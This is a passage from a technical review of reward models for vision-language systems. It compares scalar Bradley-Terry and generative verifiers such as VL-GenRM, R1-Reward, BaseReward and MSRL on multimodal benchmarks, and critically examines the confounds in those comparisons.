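Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2025) extend written reasoning to images in *VL-GENRM*. Their concern is that rejected answers in the training data often come from a VLM and contain its typical mistakes, such as invented objects, wrong colours and miscounts. A bare preference label doesn't identify the mistake. They argue that a verifier trained on such labels may absorb the errors, a problem they call negative example amplification.

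The analogy is loose because the Yes-or-No loss trains the verifier to predict the verdict, not the text of the rejected answer. A more convincing version of the argument is that a verifier trained on labels alone can learn a shortcut, because the labels don't identify the error as a rationale would.

Their method has six steps:

1. A weak VLM answers questions from about 10,000 examples that already have a good answer. Its answers are the candidate negatives.
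2. A model lists the objects that each negative mentions, and object detectors search the image for them. If the detectors don't find one of the objects, the researchers keep the answer as a hallucination.
3. A stronger VLM checks the other negatives. If one is roughly correct, a language model replaces it by changing objects in the good answer.
4. Qwen2-VL-72B writes a critique of each good and bad answer, with the detected objects as a guide.
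5. The verifier learns to write the critique and then "Yes" or "No".
6. In two further rounds, the verifier writes its own critiques for 5,000 new examples. The researchers keep those where the good answer scores at least 0.3 above the bad one, and fine-tune on them. The second round also excludes gaps above 0.99.

Detectors provide information that doesn't depend on a VLM's own judgment, but they miss some objects. If a detector misses a cup in the image, step 2 labels a correct mention of the cup as a hallucination.

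Zhang and colleagues did train a Bradley-Terry baseline. They also trained a model with DPO and a direct Yes-or-No verifier, and compared all of these with a VLM acting as a judge. These are the results on VL-RewardBench with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen backbone, in per cent:

| Method | Overall | Hallucination | Reasoning | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 49.2 | 47.8 | 53.5 | 47.5 |
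| VLM as judge | 57.9 | 53.6 | 69.8 | 54.9 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 70.1 | 46.9 | 53.6 |
| Direct Yes or No | 64.5 | 68.9 | 54.4 | 63.9 |
| VL-GenRM | 72.3 | 82.4 | 58.8 | 54.6 |

(The paper's appendix gives VL-GenRM 70.2% overall instead.)

The Bradley-Terry baseline does no better than guessing. Skywork-VL Reward reached 73.1% with the same loss and far more data, so the baseline's result is weak evidence of how well the loss can perform.

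VL-GenRM's lead over the direct verifier comes mainly from the hallucination test, and it does worse on general requests. Its training data may suit the hallucination test well. One of its rejected captions changes a zebra to a deer and leaves the rest almost word for word, much like the injected errors in POVID, which supplied some of the test pairs. Zhang and colleagues compared the wording of their data with the benchmark's and concluded that the similarity doesn't fully explain the gain.

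They also varied the training data, which gives a better test of their argument:

| Training data | Qwen: hallucination | Qwen: reasoning | Qwen: overall | InternVL: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare pairs | 70.1 | 46.9 | 61.8 | 67.3 |
| Pairs checked by detectors | 78.2 | 50.6 | 67.3 | 67.9 |
| With descriptive rationales | 60.4 | 56.0 | 57.0 | 62.4 |
| With critiques | 78.5 | 62.3 | 70.9 | 71.4 |

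(The first row for Qwen matches the DPO row of the previous table in every category, so one of the two may be a copying error.)

The verifier performed worse with descriptive rationales than with bare labels, so adding an explanation isn't enough to improve it. The prompt for descriptive rationales gave the writer the verdict and asked for a step-by-step justification, while the prompt for critiques asked it to point out only important errors. A justification contains many claims about the image, any of which could be invented. The verifier then learns to write in the same way, which may be why its accuracy on hallucination was almost 18 points lower than with checked pairs.

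The extra rounds of training raised Qwen's overall accuracy from 70.9% to 72.6%. Its accuracy rose from 78.5% to 83.6% on hallucination but fell from 62.3% to 57.9% on reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues also used the verifiers for best-of-16 selection on LLaVA-Wild, a benchmark of open-ended questions about images. VL-GenRM raised the scores of all three VLMs they tried by 0.5 to 1.5 points. The Bradley-Terry model lowered the scores of two of them, by 2.7 and 4.7 points. With the third, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the Bradley-Terry model scored 74.2 against VL-GenRM's 73.0, although the paper describes VL-GenRM as consistently ahead.

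### Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning

A verifier trained to imitate rationales learns their writer's style. With reinforcement learning, the verifier is the policy being trained. It writes its own reasoning, and its reward depends on whether its final verdict matches the preference label.

In *R1-Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a pairwise judge this way, starting from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct. The judge compares the two answers in writing and then outputs "1" or "2", with no ties allowed. Reinforcement learning alone worked badly, so they first trained the model to imitate reasoning that GPT-4o wrote for 200,000 preference pairs. They then ran reinforcement learning only on pairs where GPT-4o needed at least two attempts to match the label or failed three times. These are the hard pairs, but they probably include many of the mislabelled ones.

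Rewarding only the verdict had an odd effect. The judge would argue that answer 2 was better and then output "1". If the label happened to be "1", training reinforced the contradiction. The researchers therefore had a second VLM check whether the reasoning and verdict agreed, and used this reward:

reward = result × (1 + 0.5 × consistency) + 0.5 × format

Each term is 1 or 0. When the output follows the required format, a right verdict gets a reward of 2 if it follows from the reasoning and 1.5 if it contradicts it, while a wrong verdict gets 0.5 in either case. Consistency therefore raises the reward only when the verdict is right. But the consistency check doesn't establish that the reasoning describes the image accurately.

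Training was also unstable. The algorithm subtracts the batch's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the "advantage", determines how strongly to reinforce each output. If 255 verdicts in a batch receive a reward of 1 and one receives 0, the wrong one gets an advantage of about −16. Zhang and colleagues set any advantage beyond ±3 to zero, which prevents a destructive update but means the judge learns nothing from the batch's only mistake. The Bradley-Terry loss handles this case better because the update strength on a misranked pair approaches 1 but never exceeds it.

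On VL-RewardBench, R1-Reward has a macro average of 71.4%, or 76.4% with a vote over 15 samples. The reported overall accuracy of 71.9% doesn't match the category scores, which give 77.2% when weighted by the number of pairs. The training data draws on four of the five preference datasets behind the benchmark, so it may include some test pairs. On Multimodal RewardBench, which overlaps less with the training data, R1-Reward scores 82.2%, compared with 71.9% for the best earlier models in the comparison. Voting raises R1-Reward's score on this benchmark by only 1.1 points.

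Zhang and colleagues also report that at least one of 15 sampled verdicts is right on nearly every pair. This is weak support for their suggestion that the judge could eventually classify everything correctly, because random guessing between two possible verdicts would be right at least once in 15 tries on 99.997% of pairs.

*Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to generated images and videos as well as text answers. Its model, UnifiedReward-Think, first learns to imitate GPT-4o's reasoning on a small set of image comparisons. It then judges a much larger collection of pairs. The researchers fine-tune it on its reasoning for the pairs it judged correctly and use the pairs it got wrong for reinforcement learning.

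The reward is 1 for a right verdict plus 1 for the correct format. The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several judgments of the same pair and compares their rewards. If two of eight judgments are right and all eight follow the format, the average reward is 1.25. The right judgments get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the pair about which judgment to prefer. The reward doesn't check consistency, so a correctly formatted judgment with a right verdict earns the full 2 points even if its reasoning is contradictory.

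Wang and colleagues report that UnifiedReward-Think also beats earlier models when it answers without writing its reasoning. If so, a developer could train the model to write its reasoning, then have it skip that step when scoring.

### Where these judges fail

Position bias can decide a close comparison. Suppose a pairwise judge's log-odds favour A over B by 0.5, but position bias adds 1 to the log-odds of whichever answer comes first. The judge then gives A a probability of σ(1.5), or 82%, when A is first and σ(−0.5), or 38%, when B is first, so it favours the first answer both times. Averaging the log-odds over both orders cancels the bias and gives A 62%, but requires running the judge twice.

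R1-Reward balances its training data so that the preferred answer appears first in half of the examples. This removes the incentive to favour one position, but the judge may still change its verdict when the answers are swapped.

A judge can also invent visual details in its written reasoning. If it writes that a road sign has two arrows when the sign has three, every later token depends on that sentence, so the judge becomes more likely to accept "two" as the right answer. Voting helps if the other samples describe the sign correctly. It does little if the vision encoder lost the third arrow, because all the samples then start from the same faulty information.

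Judges that write a rating tend to give coarse scores. If a judge rates eight answers on a ten-point scale and gives them all 7, 8 or 9, at least three must have the same score. The probability of "Yes", P(Yes), is a much finer score, though writing a rationale first can make it coarser. Once the judge has written that an answer is wrong, P(Yes) may be close to zero whether the error is small or large. Averaging P(Yes) over several rationales restores some of the difference.

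Li and colleagues studied which errors VLM judges miss on VL-RewardBench and concluded that perception is a bigger obstacle than reasoning. They tagged 895 pairs by the mistake in the rejected answer. The mistake was about whether an object was present in 531 pairs, and about recognition, such as reading text or identifying a scene, in 184. GPT-4o-mini misjudged 67.9% of the object pairs, and Qwen2-VL-7B misjudged 80.9% of the recognition pairs. The average error rate on reasoning pairs was 41.8%.

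The way the benchmark was built exaggerates this gap. The filter for hard pairs, described earlier, used four models, including Qwen2-VL-7B, and applied to the general and hallucination pairs but not to the reasoning pairs. Error rates well above 50% suggest that this selection explains a good part of the result. On pairs sampled at random from the same sources, Gemini models got more than 95% right. The reasoning pairs also involve images, so some of the errors on them may be failures of perception too.

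The pattern reverses in judges trained for the task. R1-Reward gets 85.7% of the hallucination pairs and 64.8% of the reasoning pairs right, and VL-GenRM gets 82.4% and 58.8%. Training data that resembles the hallucination pairs may partly explain this. Still, the weakness Li and colleagues found seems to affect untrained judges on hard pairs more than generative verifiers in general.

### Written reasoning with a Bradley-Terry loss

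None of the generative verifiers above uses the Bradley-Terry loss, but nothing about producing text rules it out. The loss needs only a score for each answer, and that score can come from a reward head or from P(Yes), with or without written reasoning:

| Source of the score | Next-token or classification loss | Bradley-Terry loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reward head | Scalar verifier compared with GenRM | Skywork-VL Reward |
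| P(Yes), no reasoning | GenRM | Variant tested by Su and colleagues |
| Written reasoning first | VL-GenRM | MM-RLHF's reward model, BTPO |

The last entry is Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization, which Feng and colleagues developed for text. The model reads one answer, writes its thoughts and then answers "Is this response good?" Let p⁺ be the average probability of "Yes" for the preferred answer over all the thoughts the model might write, and p⁻ the same for the rejected answer. The preference probability is

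P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = p⁺ / (p⁺ + p⁻)

This is Bradley and Terry's formula with P(Yes) as the strength, and the corresponding score is log p.

The written thoughts complicate training because preference data doesn't include them. The loss needs the logarithm of an average, which differs from the average of the logarithms. If two thoughts lead to P(Yes) of 0.9 and 0.1, the logarithm of the average is −0.69 and the average of the logarithms is −1.20. Applying the ordinary loss to each pair of thoughts and averaging the results would therefore optimise something else. Feng and colleagues instead estimate the gradient of the correct loss from four sampled thoughts per answer:

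gradient = −[p⁻ / (p⁺ + p⁻)] × (∇ log p⁺ − ∇ log p⁻)

The first factor is the probability of the wrong preference, the same 1 − σ(d) as in the ordinary loss. The second changes both the verdicts and the thoughts, and each thought counts in proportion to its P(Yes). Suppose the four thoughts about the preferred answer give 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. Their average is 0.5 and their weights are 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05, so training mostly encourages the first two. If p⁻ is 0.25, the model gives the right preference a probability of 67%, and the update strength is 0.33. (One printed equation in the paper has p⁺ on top in the first factor, which would reverse the weighting, but the derivation around it is correct.)

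Feng and colleagues tested the method on three sets of text pairs. The first four rows of the table use Llama-3.2-3B, and the last three use Qwen2.5-7B. The figures are pairwise accuracy in per cent.

| Model and training | Helpful and harmless | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: Bradley-Terry, no thoughts | 69.2 | 58.7 | 77.2 |
| Llama: Bradley-Terry, thoughts written in advance | 69.1 | 59.6 | 78.1 |
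| Llama: BTPO | 70.5 | 61.4 | 81.6 |
| Llama: BTPO without the first factor | 59.1 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| Qwen: pairwise judge trained with GRPO | 64.7 | 52.2 | 53.7 |
| Qwen: RM-R1, an existing pairwise judge | 62.7 | 52.2 | 55.0 |
| Qwen: BTPO | 70.4 | 61.4 | 85.4 |

Thoughts that the untrained model wrote in advance added at most one point. Training the thoughts along with the scores added between 1.3 and 4.4 points over the plain Bradley-Terry model. Much of the method's success depends on the first factor, which concentrates on the pairs that the model ranks wrongly. Removing it lowered performance on mathematics by almost 20 points.

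The pairwise judges trained with GRPO did worse overall than plain Bradley-Terry models. They may have been at a disadvantage because Feng and colleagues didn't first give them examples of reasoning to imitate, a step that R1-Reward's developers found necessary. RM-R1 had that preparation but did no better, even after further training on the same pairs. In the tests, each judge wrote only one rationale per verdict, so the results don't show how much voting over several rationales would have helped.

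## Bradley-Terry baselines against generative verifiers

Researchers can study what a verifier gains from producing text by comparing it with a scalar reward model, which is close to the same judge without the text. Both can start from the same VLM and learn from the same preference pairs, but the reward model outputs only a number. If the verifier is more accurate, the generated text is the natural explanation.

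That explanation holds only if the verifier and the scalar model differ in no other way, but they usually do. A pairwise verifier takes both answers as input together. A reasoning verifier is often trained on explanations written by GPT-4o, which contain information that the labels lack. Some verifiers also go through a second round of training that the scalar model does not.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

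The training data probably matters most. In *DT2IT-MRM*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained one scalar model on 50,000 pairs from MM-RLHF and another on 50,000 pairs they had built themselves. The first scored 51.2% on VL-RewardBench and the second scored 75.9%. Changing only the data raised the score by almost 25 points, more than any gap between scalar and generative models in the comparisons below.

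The backbone matters too. In *BaseReward*, replacing InternVL3-8B with Qwen2.5-VL-7B raised a scalar model's overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 74.8% to 79.8%.

Extra training is harder to match because an ordinary scalar model can't learn from a written explanation. But it can learn from additional labelled pairs and a second pass over the difficult ones. If only the verifier gets this extra training, the comparison measures the effect of the training as well as the text.

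The last condition is how much compute each model uses to make a judgment. A scalar score takes one forward pass, while a verifier may write several hundred words and then vote over 16 attempts. One option is to run each model in its usual way and report the compute used. Another is to give both the same amount of compute, in which case the scalar model could use a larger backbone or be replaced by an average over several models.

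### Six judges from one dataset

*BaseReward* has the most useful comparison. The researchers built several types of judge from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and about 200,000 preference pairs, the same pairs that R1-Reward's developers used for imitation training. The table gives the unweighted average of the category scores on each benchmark, in per cent. The column without safety gives the same average, recalculated without the safety scores.

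| Judge | Multimodal RewardBench | The same without safety | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, Bradley-Terry loss | 64.5 | 68.1 | 75.6 |
| Answers "1" or "2", untrained | 64.4 | 62.2 | 53.1 |
| Answers "1" or "2", fine-tuned | 69.3 | 68.3 | 73.1 |
| Writes a critique, then a scalar score | 63.9 | 61.4 | 62.8 |
| Imitates GPT-4o's reasoning | 72.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 |
| R1-Reward | 82.2 | 79.3 | 71.4 |

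(The paper also has an "overall" column, which gives the scalar model 70.0. That is the mean of its scores on the two benchmarks.)

The scalar model is most directly comparable to the fine-tuned judge that outputs "1" or "2", because they share a backbone and labels and neither generates reasoning. The generative judge leads by 4.8 points on Multimodal RewardBench. The whole lead comes from safety, where it scores 75.3% and the scalar model scores 42.9%, while the two tie on the other categories.

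The scalar model's score of 42.9% on the safety pairs is worse than guessing. In the public release, these pairs test for bias, and the right reply is often "unclear". The scalar model must have learned to prefer replies that give a definite answer. The untrained VLM already got 77.6% of these pairs right, so the generative judge kept an ability that the scalar model lost.

The researchers argue that the generative judge's advantage here comes from the VLM's existing knowledge, and that a scalar model could match it with suitable data. Their later experiments support this for safety. A scalar model trained only on MMPR, a multimodal dataset, scored 97.7% on the same category, and one trained only on the text dataset Tulu-3 scored 94.7%. Still, developers don't always know what their data lacks, and in this experiment the generative judge performed better despite the gap.

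On VL-RewardBench, the scalar model leads the generative judge by 2.5 points, but that lead may depend on its reward head. The paper describes this type of model as having a linear head, yet in its own test a linear head scores 70.3%, almost 3 points below the generative judge. A two-layer head scores 75.6%, the same as the scalar model in the comparison.

Written reasoning helped little without reinforcement learning. The judge that imitated GPT-4o's reasoning matched the scalar model on Multimodal RewardBench with safety excluded, but trailed it by 11.5 points on VL-RewardBench. The critique-writing judge, which follows the MM-RLHF design, trailed the scalar model on both benchmarks. The researchers attribute this to the critiques, which GPT-4o generated without the annotators' notes that MM-RLHF started from.

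The remaining judge, R1-Reward, leads the scalar model by about 11 points on Multimodal RewardBench, even with safety excluded. It is the only judge in the table that was trained with reinforcement learning on hard pairs. The scalar model had no such second stage, so the lead doesn't show how much written reasoning contributes by itself. R1-Reward's scores in the table match those of the published model elsewhere in the paper, so the researchers probably copied them or tested the released model instead of training their own.

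Zhang and colleagues report that R1-Reward's original evaluation always put the preferred answer first, which would inflate the score of any model that favours the first position. When they tested the released model themselves, it scored 53.0% on Multimodal RewardBench and 50.8% overall on VL-RewardBench.

Their figures may be too low. They found that R1-Reward often got stuck repeating itself, so their program couldn't extract a verdict. On code, it scored 27.5% in their test, far below chance, which suggests they counted missing verdicts as wrong. R1-Reward's real accuracy could lie anywhere between the two sets of results, so I wouldn't base an argument on either.

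### The BaseReward recipe

The researchers chose the scalar design for their own model because it is cheap to run, and then tested its parts one at a time. They began with the reward head:

| Layers in the head | Activation function | VL-RewardBench, macro average | MM-RLHF's 170 test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 70.3 | 87.1 |
| 2 | None | 71.0 | 90.0 |
| 2 | Tanh | 73.7 | 90.1 |
| 2 | SiLU | 75.6 | 92.9 |
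| 3 | SiLU | 70.8 | 90.6 |
| 4 | SiLU | 68.6 | 88.2 |
| 5 | SiLU | 72.7 | 88.8 |

An activation function is the nonlinear step between layers, and SiLU multiplies each number by the logistic function of that number. Two layers without an activation function can only compute a linear function, so the first two rows describe equivalent heads. The differences between their results, 0.7 points on one test and 2.9 on the other, give a rough idea of the noise. The drop at four layers and the recovery at five also look like noise. Two layers with SiLU may have a real advantage, but it isn't universal, since Zhang and colleagues got some of the best results of any scalar model with a plain linear head.

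Two common additions to the loss didn't help. The first penalises (r⁺ + r⁻)², the squared sum of the two scores, which pulls each pair's scores towards a midpoint of zero. This would fix the constant c(x) that the Bradley-Terry loss leaves free, but accuracy generally fell as the researchers increased the penalty. The second divides each score by the logarithm of the answer's length, to discourage favouring long answers. That didn't help either, so the final model uses the ordinary loss.

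The choice of data had larger effects. The researchers tried eleven datasets separately and kept seven, totalling 2.8 million pairs. Four of the seven contain only text. A scalar model trained on one of these, Olmo-2, scored 71.4% on Multimodal RewardBench, compared with 67.9% for a model trained on R1-Reward's multimodal pairs. On VL-RewardBench, the text-trained model scored lower, at 65.0% compared with 75.6%. That makes sense, since maths and safety carry over from text, while most of VL-RewardBench tests for hallucination. None of the datasets taught the model to judge code.

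The final BaseReward model scores 80.9% (macro average) on VL-RewardBench and 72.8% on Multimodal RewardBench. Averaging its reward scores with those of a second model, built on the older Qwen2-VL-7B, raises these results to 82.9% and 73.6%. This averaging is the scalar counterpart of voting, and it requires training a second model and running one extra forward pass per answer.

### Training a policy with each judge

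The researchers also used BaseReward and R1-Reward to train the same policy, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with GRPO. The policy wrote eight answers to each prompt. BaseReward scored each answer once. R1-Reward can only compare answers, so it judged all 56 ordered pairs, and an answer's reward was the sum of its results. Every 100 prompts therefore required 800 forward passes from BaseReward and 5,600 written judgments from R1-Reward.

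The prompts came with reference answers, so the researchers could also try a simple rule that gives 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. A hybrid gave 1 for a match and passed BaseReward's score through the logistic function for every other answer. Here are five of the nine results:

| Reward | Hallucination | MMStar | LLaVA-Wild | WildVision | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 43.1 | 54.7 | 82.3 | 48.4 | 61.8 |
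| R1-Reward | 44.9 | 55.7 | 82.7 | 51.4 | 61.2 |
| Exact match | 46.3 | 55.7 | 80.3 | 46.4 | 63.1 |
| BaseReward | 45.4 | 56.3 | 84.0 | 54.0 | 60.9 |
| Hybrid | 47.5 | 56.9 | 85.0 | 54.0 | 64.3 |

R1-Reward is slightly ahead of BaseReward on MathVista and MMBench, although *BaseReward* describes its model as better on every benchmark. Most of the other gaps are around a point or less. The clearest difference is on WildVision, which tests conversation. Training with either reward model slightly lowered the policy's MathVista score, whereas training with the exact-match rule raised it.

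So the scalar model did at least as well with far less computation. However, BaseReward was trained on 2.8 million pairs and R1-Reward on about 200,000, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether generating text helps.

The hybrid has a theoretical weakness because the reward gap between right and wrong answers depends on a constant for each prompt that the preference labels don't determine. If the constant puts all the scores near 5, wrong answers earn about 0.99, almost as much as a right one. If it puts them near −5, wrong answers earn about 0.01. This didn't seem to hurt the hybrid, and GRPO may have limited the damage by rescaling the rewards within each group of answers.

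### MSRL's matched baselines

*MSRL* includes a second comparison, between a scalar and a generative reward model trained on the same multimodal preference pairs. Both use InternVL3.5 as the backbone, at two sizes. According to the supplement, both were trained for one epoch with the same learning rate and batch size, and neither was trained on written reasoning. The last column shows the full MSRL method, which is generative and had much more training. Scores are in per cent.

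| Test | Scalar, 4B | Generative, 4B | Scalar, 8B | Generative, 8B | MSRL, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 61.2 | 60.5 | 64.3 | 66.6 | 75.9 |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 71.2 | 69.3 | 74.9 | 76.2 | 80.5 |
| GenAI-Bench, images | 69.0 | 62.3 | 72.3 | 70.2 | 75.7 |
| ShareGPTVideo | 72.2 | 70.4 | 74.5 | 80.6 | 85.5 |
| GenAI-Bench, video | 76.4 | 75.9 | 70.3 | 68.3 | 81.4 |
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 73.2 | 71.6 | 76.4 | 78.2 | 80.1 |

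The scalar model is ahead on all six tests at 4 billion parameters, but the generative model is ahead on four of them at 8 billion. Larger VLMs might have more useful knowledge for a generative judge to draw on, but one run at each of two sizes can't establish a trend. Given VL-RewardBench's category sizes, each macro average has a standard error of about 1.6 points from sampling alone, so a gap of 2.3 points could easily be chance. Training adds more noise. On GenAI-Bench's videos, the scalar model scored 6.1 points lower with the larger backbone, and the generative model scored 7.6 lower.

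The scalar model was better at judging generated images at both sizes, by 6.7 and 2.1 points. This is weak evidence against the idea that reading both candidates together must help with images, because no other test in the table uses still images as candidates.

The full method starts from the observation that text preferences are plentiful and multimodal ones are scarce. It has three stages:

1. The model learns the format of a reasoned judgment from 40,000 text examples with explanations. It then goes through reinforcement learning on 400,000 text preference pairs, with a reward for a correct verdict and another for the correct format. The vision encoder stays frozen.
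2. The researchers replace the images and videos in about 20,000 multimodal pairs with captions by GPT-5 and continue the reinforcement learning. The model then judges pairs several times from the captions, and the researchers keep the most confident judgment that agrees with the majority. They fine-tune the model to write the caption and that judgment from the image itself.
3. The model goes through reinforcement learning on about 20,000 multimodal pairs with the real images and videos.

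The result is a macro average of 75.9% on VL-RewardBench, 11.6 points above the scalar baseline. But the scalar baseline had none of the 400,000 text pairs, the 40,000 explanations or the GPT-5 captions. When the researchers removed the first stage, MSRL's score fell to 68.8%. That is still 4.5 points above the scalar model, but most of the lead has gone. Removing the third stage instead left 72.6%, so the text stage contributes more than the final training on images. (Removing the first stage also removed the fine-tuning on explanations, so the drop isn't due to the 400,000 pairs alone.)

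The researchers also replaced VL-RewardBench's images with GPT-5's captions and tested models from the caption stage on this text-only version. The model trained on the best data mixture scored 75.5%, about the same as the finished model scores with the images. This helps explain why text is so useful here, since with a good enough description, most of the remaining work is reading and comparing text.

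A scalar model could also learn from the text pairs. The Bradley-Terry loss requires only a chosen and a rejected answer, and the results for Olmo-2 suggest that text pairs would help on Multimodal RewardBench. The benefit on VL-RewardBench is less clear. The scalar model couldn't use the explanations directly, so if it still scored below the generative verifier after training on the same labels, that would be better evidence that written reasoning helps than the current table provides.

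The two also differ in how much computation they need. MSRL writes a caption, comments on both answers and compares them before it gives a verdict. Voting over 16 such judgments raises its VL-RewardBench score to 77.5%, a gain of 1.6 points. BaseReward gained 2.1 points on the same measure by averaging two scalar models.

### Omni-Reward's two models

*Omni-Reward* also reports one scalar model and one generative model, and the scalar model scores higher. On the project's own benchmark, with ties excluded, it scores 74.5% over the seven tasks that both models can handle, compared with 69.7% for the generative model. On VL-RewardBench, the macro averages are 78.7% for the scalar model and 73.7% for the generative model.

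The scalar model, though, was trained on all 317,000 pairs, while the generative one was trained with reinforcement learning on 10,000 of them, about 3%, with no examples of reasoning to imitate. The scalar model also uses MiniCPM-o-2.6 as its backbone, while the generative one uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When prompted to judge without further training, these backbones score 62.1% and 67.4% on the same seven tasks, so the scalar model improved on its backbone by about 12 points and the generative model by about 2. The scalar model's larger gain is unsurprising, since it was trained on about 30 times as many pairs.

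The scalar model's lead also depends on the pairs it was trained on. When trained without pairs that state a criterion, as the benchmark's questions do, the model falls from 64.8% to 58.3% accuracy with ties counted, below the generative model's 60.2%. The scalar figures are slightly high because the researchers chose the tie cutoff that gave the highest accuracy.

Generated images are an exception, with the generative model scoring 71.2% and the scalar model 67.1%, the opposite of the result in *MSRL*. Qwen2.5-VL-7B already had a 7-point advantage on this task before any training, which may fully explain the difference.

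### Current standings

These are some of the strongest VL-RewardBench scores in the papers above, in per cent:

| Judge | Kind | Macro average | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaseReward, average of two models | Scalar | 82.9 | 84.4 |
| BaseReward | Scalar | 80.9 | 82.2 |
| Omni-Reward, scalar model | Scalar | 78.7 | 76.3 |
| DT2IT-MRM, 8B | Scalar | 77.0 | 83.5 |
| MSRL, 8B, 16 votes | Generative | 77.5 | Not given |
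| MSRL, 8B | Generative | 75.9 | Not given |
| Omni-Reward, generative model | Generative | 73.7 | 69.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, prompted | Generative | 73.4 | Not given |
| MR. Judge, 7B | Generative | 71.1 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | Generative | 67.0 | 70.2 |

There are reasons to be cautious about BaseReward's lead. Zhang and colleagues point out that its category scores are inconsistent with its overall score of 82.2%. Weighted by the number of pairs, the category scores average about 86%. The model and part of its training data aren't public, so nobody else can check the results. Its training data also includes RLAIF-V, which overlaps with the benchmark.

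The evidence for DT2IT-MRM is stronger because its developers removed overlapping samples. The model is a scalar reward model built on Qwen3-VL-8B and trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on 929,000 pairs. For 337,000 of these pairs, a single VLM wrote several answers to each question so that the chosen and rejected answers would share a style. GPT-5.2 then scored the answers both side by side and separately, and the developers kept a pair only if both sets of scores favored the same answer.

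Another 133,000 pairs come from people's choices between generated images. The prompt contains both images, and the two candidate answers are statements such as "Image 1 is better than Image 2" and its opposite. The reward head learns to score the true statement higher, so this scalar model processes both images together, as a pairwise verifier does. With 50,000 pairs, this format gave 56.5% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 46.0% for the format in *Omni-Reward*, which scores each image separately.

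The rest are existing datasets that the researchers cleaned with the help of their own reward models. Adding them uncleaned lowered the VL-RewardBench score from 79.1% to 77.9%, while adding the cleaned versions raised it to 83.5%.

One of the best scalar models learned largely from labels produced by a generative judge, GPT-5.2, and it now beats that judge by 13 points. GPT-5.2 was given the correct answers when it labelled the training pairs, but not when it was tested on the benchmark. The scalar model's success is therefore partly due to generated judgments, made once in advance rather than each time a response is scored.

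The generative judge Gemini 3 Pro is ahead on Multimodal RewardBench, where *MSRL* reports its average as 91.1%. By the same formula, DT2IT-MRM would get 82.8% and MSRL's own 8-billion-parameter model 80.5%. Among the categories *MSRL* lists, Gemini's lead over DT2IT-MRM is largest on knowledge (94.2% against 75.7%), where a small backbone is probably at the greatest disadvantage. Nobody outside Google can put a reward head on Gemini 3 Pro, so there is no scalar baseline with the same backbone.

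There is very little evidence on how scalar models perform on Multimodal RewardBench 2. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* reports that a linear head on a frozen backbone matches GPT-4o on the benchmark, using about a thousandth of the compute of full fine-tuning. Because GPT-4o is a 2024 model, this result is more about compute efficiency than a sign that scalar models lead. The same kind of head can also score lower than its own backbone used as a generative judge.

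### Why leaderboards can't settle it

Rankings like these reflect differences in data, backbone, size and compute, and the same model's score varies between papers. UnifiedReward, a generative judge with 7 billion parameters, has a VL-RewardBench macro average of 58.8% in *DT2IT-MRM*, 66.5% in *Omni-Reward* and 70.8% in *MSRL*. The scalar model from *Omni-Reward* drops from 78.7% to 64.8% in Zhang and colleagues' test. These differences of 12 and 14 points for a single model are larger than most of the gaps between scalar and generative models.

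Papers also calculate averages differently. *MSRL* merges the general and reasoning categories of Multimodal RewardBench before averaging, which gives those pairs less weight than in other papers. In its table, R1-Reward averages 80.0%, just below MSRL's 80.5%. R1-Reward's score in the merged category is listed as 58.8%, but its published scores there average 78.6%. Using the published figure would raise its overall average to 84.9% and put it in the lead. In the retest, however, it scored only 53.0% in the merged category.

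A fairly small experiment would be more informative than another leaderboard. A researcher could start from MSRL's 8-billion-parameter backbone and train a scalar model on MSRL's 400,000 text pairs, then on its 20,000 multimodal pairs. They could train a second model on the same pairs to answer "A" or "B" without reasoning. If both models came close to 75.9% on VL-RewardBench, MSRL's improvement could be credited to the text data. If both stayed near 65%, the case for written reasoning and the reinforcement learning that trains it would be much stronger.

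## Using the scores to select outputs and train models

High pairwise accuracy on a benchmark doesn't guarantee that a reward model will be useful for best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning. Other models wrote most of the benchmark's answers, and both uses depend on properties of the scores that accuracy doesn't measure.

### What each use needs from a score

Suppose a policy writes four answers to one question, A, B, C and D, and a reward model scores them 3, 2, 1 and −2. Best-of-N selection returns A. GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm described earlier, turns each score into an advantage,

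advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

and then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. A developer could also accept every answer above a fixed threshold, such as 1.5, perhaps to clean a training set or to decide whether an answer is good enough to show a user.

The table compares these scores with three other sets that put the answers in the same order. Pairwise accuracy is identical in all four rows.

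| Scores for A, B, C, D | Best-of-4 returns | Advantages | Accepted above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, −2 | A | 1.07, 0.53, 0, −1.60 | A, B |
| All lowered by 5: −2, −3, −4, −7 | A | 1.07, 0.53, 0, −1.60 | None |
| All doubled: 6, 4, 2, −4 | A | 1.07, 0.53, 0, −1.60 | A, B, C |
| Spaced differently: 9, 2, 1, 0 | A | 1.70, −0.28, −0.57, −0.85 | A, B |

Best-of-N selection depends only on which answer to a prompt scores highest. Swapping two lower-ranked answers, such as C and D, would lower pairwise accuracy without changing which answer the system returns.

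Lowering every score by 5 also lowers the group mean by 5, so the advantages stay the same, but the threshold now rejects everything. The Bradley-Terry loss is the same for the first two rows, so ordinary training doesn't ensure that a threshold that works for one question will work for the next. A developer who needs a threshold that works across questions has to collect extra data, such as the good-or-bad labels described earlier.

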